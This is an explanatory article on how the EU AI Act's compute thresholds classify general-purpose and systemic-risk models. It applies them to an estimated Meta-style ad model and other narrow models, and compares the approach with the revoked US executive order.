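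Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability but prefers it because developers can estimate it easily. It included language in the test because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. If the test's result clearly conflicts with the range of tasks a model can actually perform, the Commission classifies the model by that range.

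The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate other general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't binding, but they set out how it will enforce the Act. According to the guidelines, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

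The table applies the guidelines to five models. The ad model and the largest language model are not among the Commission's own examples.

| Model | Training operations | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | $10^{24}$ | General-purpose |
| Model that only transcribes speech | $10^{24}$ | Not general-purpose, because its task is narrow |
| Weather model | $10^{24}$ | Not general-purpose |
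| Ad model that predicts clicks and purchases | $3\times10^{24}$ | Not general-purpose |
| Language model trained on broad text | $3\times10^{25}$ | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk |

The figure for the ad model is an estimate of what a system like Meta's GEM might need. If 4,000 GPUs each perform $3\times10^{14}$ operations a second for 30 days, the total is about $3\times10^{24}$, or about 30 times the threshold for general-purpose models. But the model outputs probabilities rather than text, images or video, so it doesn't meet the other condition for being general-purpose. Even with 100 times as much compute, it wouldn't be presumed to pose systemic risk, because that presumption applies only to general-purpose models.

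The answer could change if a company built its ad system from a large language model and kept the model's ability to write. Such a system might choose an audience, write the ad and answer customers' questions, which would be hard to call a narrow range of tasks. But a company that made only minor changes to another developer's model would not take on the duties of a general-purpose model provider.

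An ad model can face supervision by the European Commission's AI Office without being a general-purpose model. A May 2026 agreement gave the office sole authority under the AI Act over AI systems integrated into the largest online platforms, as PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final amendments, which expand the office's enforcement role and postpone many high-risk duties, took effect in July. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess risks from their recommender and advertising systems, which more directly addresses the harm that ad models might cause.

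Compute thresholds also become less reliable as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that takes $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train today would take about $7\times10^{24}$ next year, putting it below the systemic-risk threshold while being just as capable. Drexler writes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a coordinated group of small models could have dangerous abilities that no single large model has. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

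A biological design model trained on protein sequences would fall outside the EU's general-purpose category for the same reason as the ad model, however much compute its developer used. In the US, by contrast, President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
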